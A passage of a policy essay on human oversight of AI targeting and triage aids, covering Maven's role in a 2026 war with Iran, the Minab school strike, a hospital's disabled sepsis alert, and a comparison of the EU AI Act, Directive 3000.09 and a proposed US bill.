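Blame can have the same effect. A reviewer's manager can see the same day that she has held up a proposal, but he finds out that she approved a wrong one only if somebody investigates. Suppose one proposal in 100 is wrong and a check catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. The organisation then gains from checking if a wrong approval does more than 167 times as much harm as the delay from one check.

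Now suppose that only one wrong approval in 20 is ever discovered. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame will then check only if a discovered error is more than 3,333 times as bad for her as one delay. Undiscovered errors also make the aid look more accurate than it is, which gives managers a reason to cut checking time further.

### Maven and the speed of targeting

In 2026 the American military used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to help choose thousands of targets in a war with Iran. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed courses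 of action. Officials maintain that people decide on the strikes.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours", and elsewhere that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds". The two figures presumably describe different parts of the work, and neither measures how long a person spends deciding whether to approve a target. Stanley also gave figures for the growth in users and data, but none for errors or civilian deaths.

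The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another would have had 86 seconds for each. There must have been many teams, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance, so the actual time per target could be far longer, and the pace alone can't show how carefully people reviewed them.

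Some lawmakers who oversee the military did not know either. Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approved strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, said that a person always did. Wittman may well be right, but a person also approves everything in the invented office, so approval alone does not show that people are in charge.

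Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, was a witness at a hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military was using AI systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Other former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

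### Whether faster analysis leaves more time for judgement

Defenders of these systems argue that they free people to think. Stanley described analysts who used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and others who were "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". Tired people who spend most of their time finding information have little time left to judge it. Software that collects the information in minutes could give them hours to consider whether a strike is right.

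The invented office shows when this would happen. Suppose each proposal there used to take 120 minutes to gather information for and 24 minutes to judge, and new software cuts the gathering to five minutes.

| | Proposals a day | Minutes gathering | Minutes judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 120 | 24 |
| Software, same output | 100 | 5 | 139 |
| Software, same time for judgement | 497 | 5 | 24 |
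| Software, ten times the output | 1,000 | 5 | 9 |

The office could handle nearly five times as many proposals without giving any of them less thought. At ten times the output, reviewers would have less than half as much time to judge each proposal as before, and with only ten reviewers they would have none. The defenders are right that the software can give reviewers more time, but whether they get it depends on how many proposals managers demand. The reported tenfold increase in targets suggests that the military used much of the saved time to strike more of them. It doesn't prove that each target got less scrutiny, because nobody outside the military knows how long reviews took before or after.

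Speed also matters in war. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, so a long check could lead to deaths. A building can't move, so checking it for another day usually does little harm. Surprise may be a good reason to hit many buildings on the first day, but the organisation sets that deadline itself, and its planners can check the buildings in the weeks before.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and argues that they should redesign it. Before allied governments fully integrate AI systems, he wants them to agree which judgements must remain human. British doctrine offers a possible dividing line. A legal adviser advises on whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser on whether it should. Software might speed up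 much of the work behind the legal advice, but the policy advice depends on matters such as whether a strike would anger an ally, for which there is no fixed rule.

### What is known about the Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A July letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), put the reported toll at at least 175 people, including about 120 children.

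The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Lawmakers have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command then held on to it, according to KEYT. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not release the report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By then, the public knew of its findings only through officials who spoke to journalists.

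The best-supported explanation is that the target information was out of date. American databases still listed the site as a military facility years after it had become a school. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American reporting, describes satellite images from 2018 that showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. The military then kept revalidating the school as a target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026).

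The role of AI is less certain. Early accounts suggested it was not to blame. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the preliminary inquiry suggested ordinary human error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. Semafor added that reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

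In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) goes further than the officials, who named AI as one of several contributors. *米軍、AIの標的選定ミスでイランの小学校を攻撃* (三村, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reporting, also lists shortened review time.

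Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If the officials are right, the reported overreliance was an error of omission, in which people took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked the information. It was also a failure of the organisation, because staff were counting on a safeguard that the supplier did not think it had provided.

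A different account appeared in July. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If so, those commanders had the warning that other staff were expecting from Maven, and their mistake was to go ahead anyway. The two accounts could each be true of different people, but they call for different remedies, and only the full report could show which mattered more.

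None of these accounts establishes that Maven or any other AI picked the school as a target. The hurry of the first day also can't explain the whole failure. Nobody acted on the analyst's note for about seven years, most of them in peacetime, so a slower review that relied on the same database could also have approved the school as a target. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at recent images or other evidence from outside the database.

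### Fewer people to look for civilians

The military had once set out to provide such evidence. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. These officials favoured the programme, and nobody can test their claim, but the work they describe would have been the most likely way to reveal a school.

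The Pentagon still had legal duties to limit civilian harm after it lost staff for that work. Lawmakers who cited a May report by its Inspector General argued that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet those duties, according to ScheerPost (2026). An official told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one.

Such a small team also makes it harder to learn about mistakes. Cooper told senators in May that the military had one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions. The officials who spoke to The Intercept disputed that Minab was the only case and expected there to be hundreds. If they are right, the low number of investigations is due more to the shortage of people looking than to accurate targeting.

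The military added safeguards after the strike. The Yeshiva World describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the main databases, and some defence officials still worry about similar errors.

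With these changes, Maven does roughly what staff had reportedly assumed it already did. Targeting experts proposed an automatic comparison with public maps, according to reporting summarised by The Decoder. This comparison takes little time and might well have flagged the school, but reviewers may check less once they know that software screens for anomalies. Nobody has published evidence on how well the new flags work or how people respond to them.

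The safeguards also came back only after a disaster that drew worldwide attention. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. With such a rule, commanders under pressure to keep going would not be the ones deciding whether to slow down.

### A hospital that switched off its alerts

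Civilian organisations also drop safeguards in a surge, sometimes for good reason. The University of Michigan's hospital used software that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, and the software began to give spurious alerts. The hospital turned it off in April 2020 (Finlayson and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

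This choice was defensible because constant false alarms make nurses less responsive to alarms and take up their time when they have least to spare, but it also meant that patients with sepsis lost a possible warning. One hospital's experience isn't enough to tell whether such decisions usually help, but here somebody noticed the problem, made a decision and could later reverse it. When a higher output target shortens review time, the safeguard may be lost without anyone deciding to give it up, so there is no decision to reverse.

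### Rules that fix the design in advance

A law can make a safeguard harder to drop if it specifies the part that people are tempted to cut. Three rules requiring human oversight of AI differ in what they specify.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that sort emergency calls or decide the order in which emergency patients get care. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

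Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a decision. It requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. A hospital could therefore buy a compliant triage aid and give its nurses ten seconds per patient, though it would be hard to call that effective oversight. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

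As passed in 2024, the Act applies Article 14 to AI used in emergency triage from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so the duties may begin later than the Act originally specified.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for testing, training and controls that operators can readily understand. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, and the directive sets no minimum time for that judgment and doesn't require independent evidence. Because the directive covers weapons, software that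 helps people draw up target lists for ordinary missiles is at the edge of its scope or outside it.

In July 2026 three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt, so the bill would not cover Patriot, the system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

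| Rule | Minimum time to decide | Independent evidence | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Only a second person's check, for some biometric systems | Someone able to understand, overrule and stop the system |
| Directive 3000.09 | None | None | "Appropriate levels" of judgement |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (proposed) | None in Axios's summary | A source that isn't AI, for five years | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop |

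The bill comes closest to requiring what a reviewer needs, which is evidence from another source. But the Minab strike shows a weakness in its wording. The military's old database listed the school as a military site. Because that database was not AI, a commander who checked the target against it would have met the requirement and confirmed the mistake. A better rule would require evidence that is recent and that the AI has not already used.

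The "or" in the bill's first requirement also matters, because oversight might mean having only a few seconds to use a veto.

Just Security describes several Senate bills from May and June that address other parts of the problem. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review, which resembles the idea of slowing people down only when the aid is likely to be wrong. Elissa Slotkin's would require AI systems used in applying force to make no more errors than trained operators. Maven would have failed that standard in early tests, where it identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton want the Pentagon to study whether people keep their skills as they use more AI.

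Just Security points out that the Senate bills leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Time is the hardest of these to legislate, because an operator may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile but need far longer to assess a building in a town. A law could instead limit how many targets one person may approve in a shift, much as aviation rules limit how many hours a pilot may fly. Commanders who wanted more strikes would then have to find more reviewers, and an inspector could later check how many targets each person had approved. Such a limit would need exceptions for self-defence, and a hurried organisation would be tempted to use them often.
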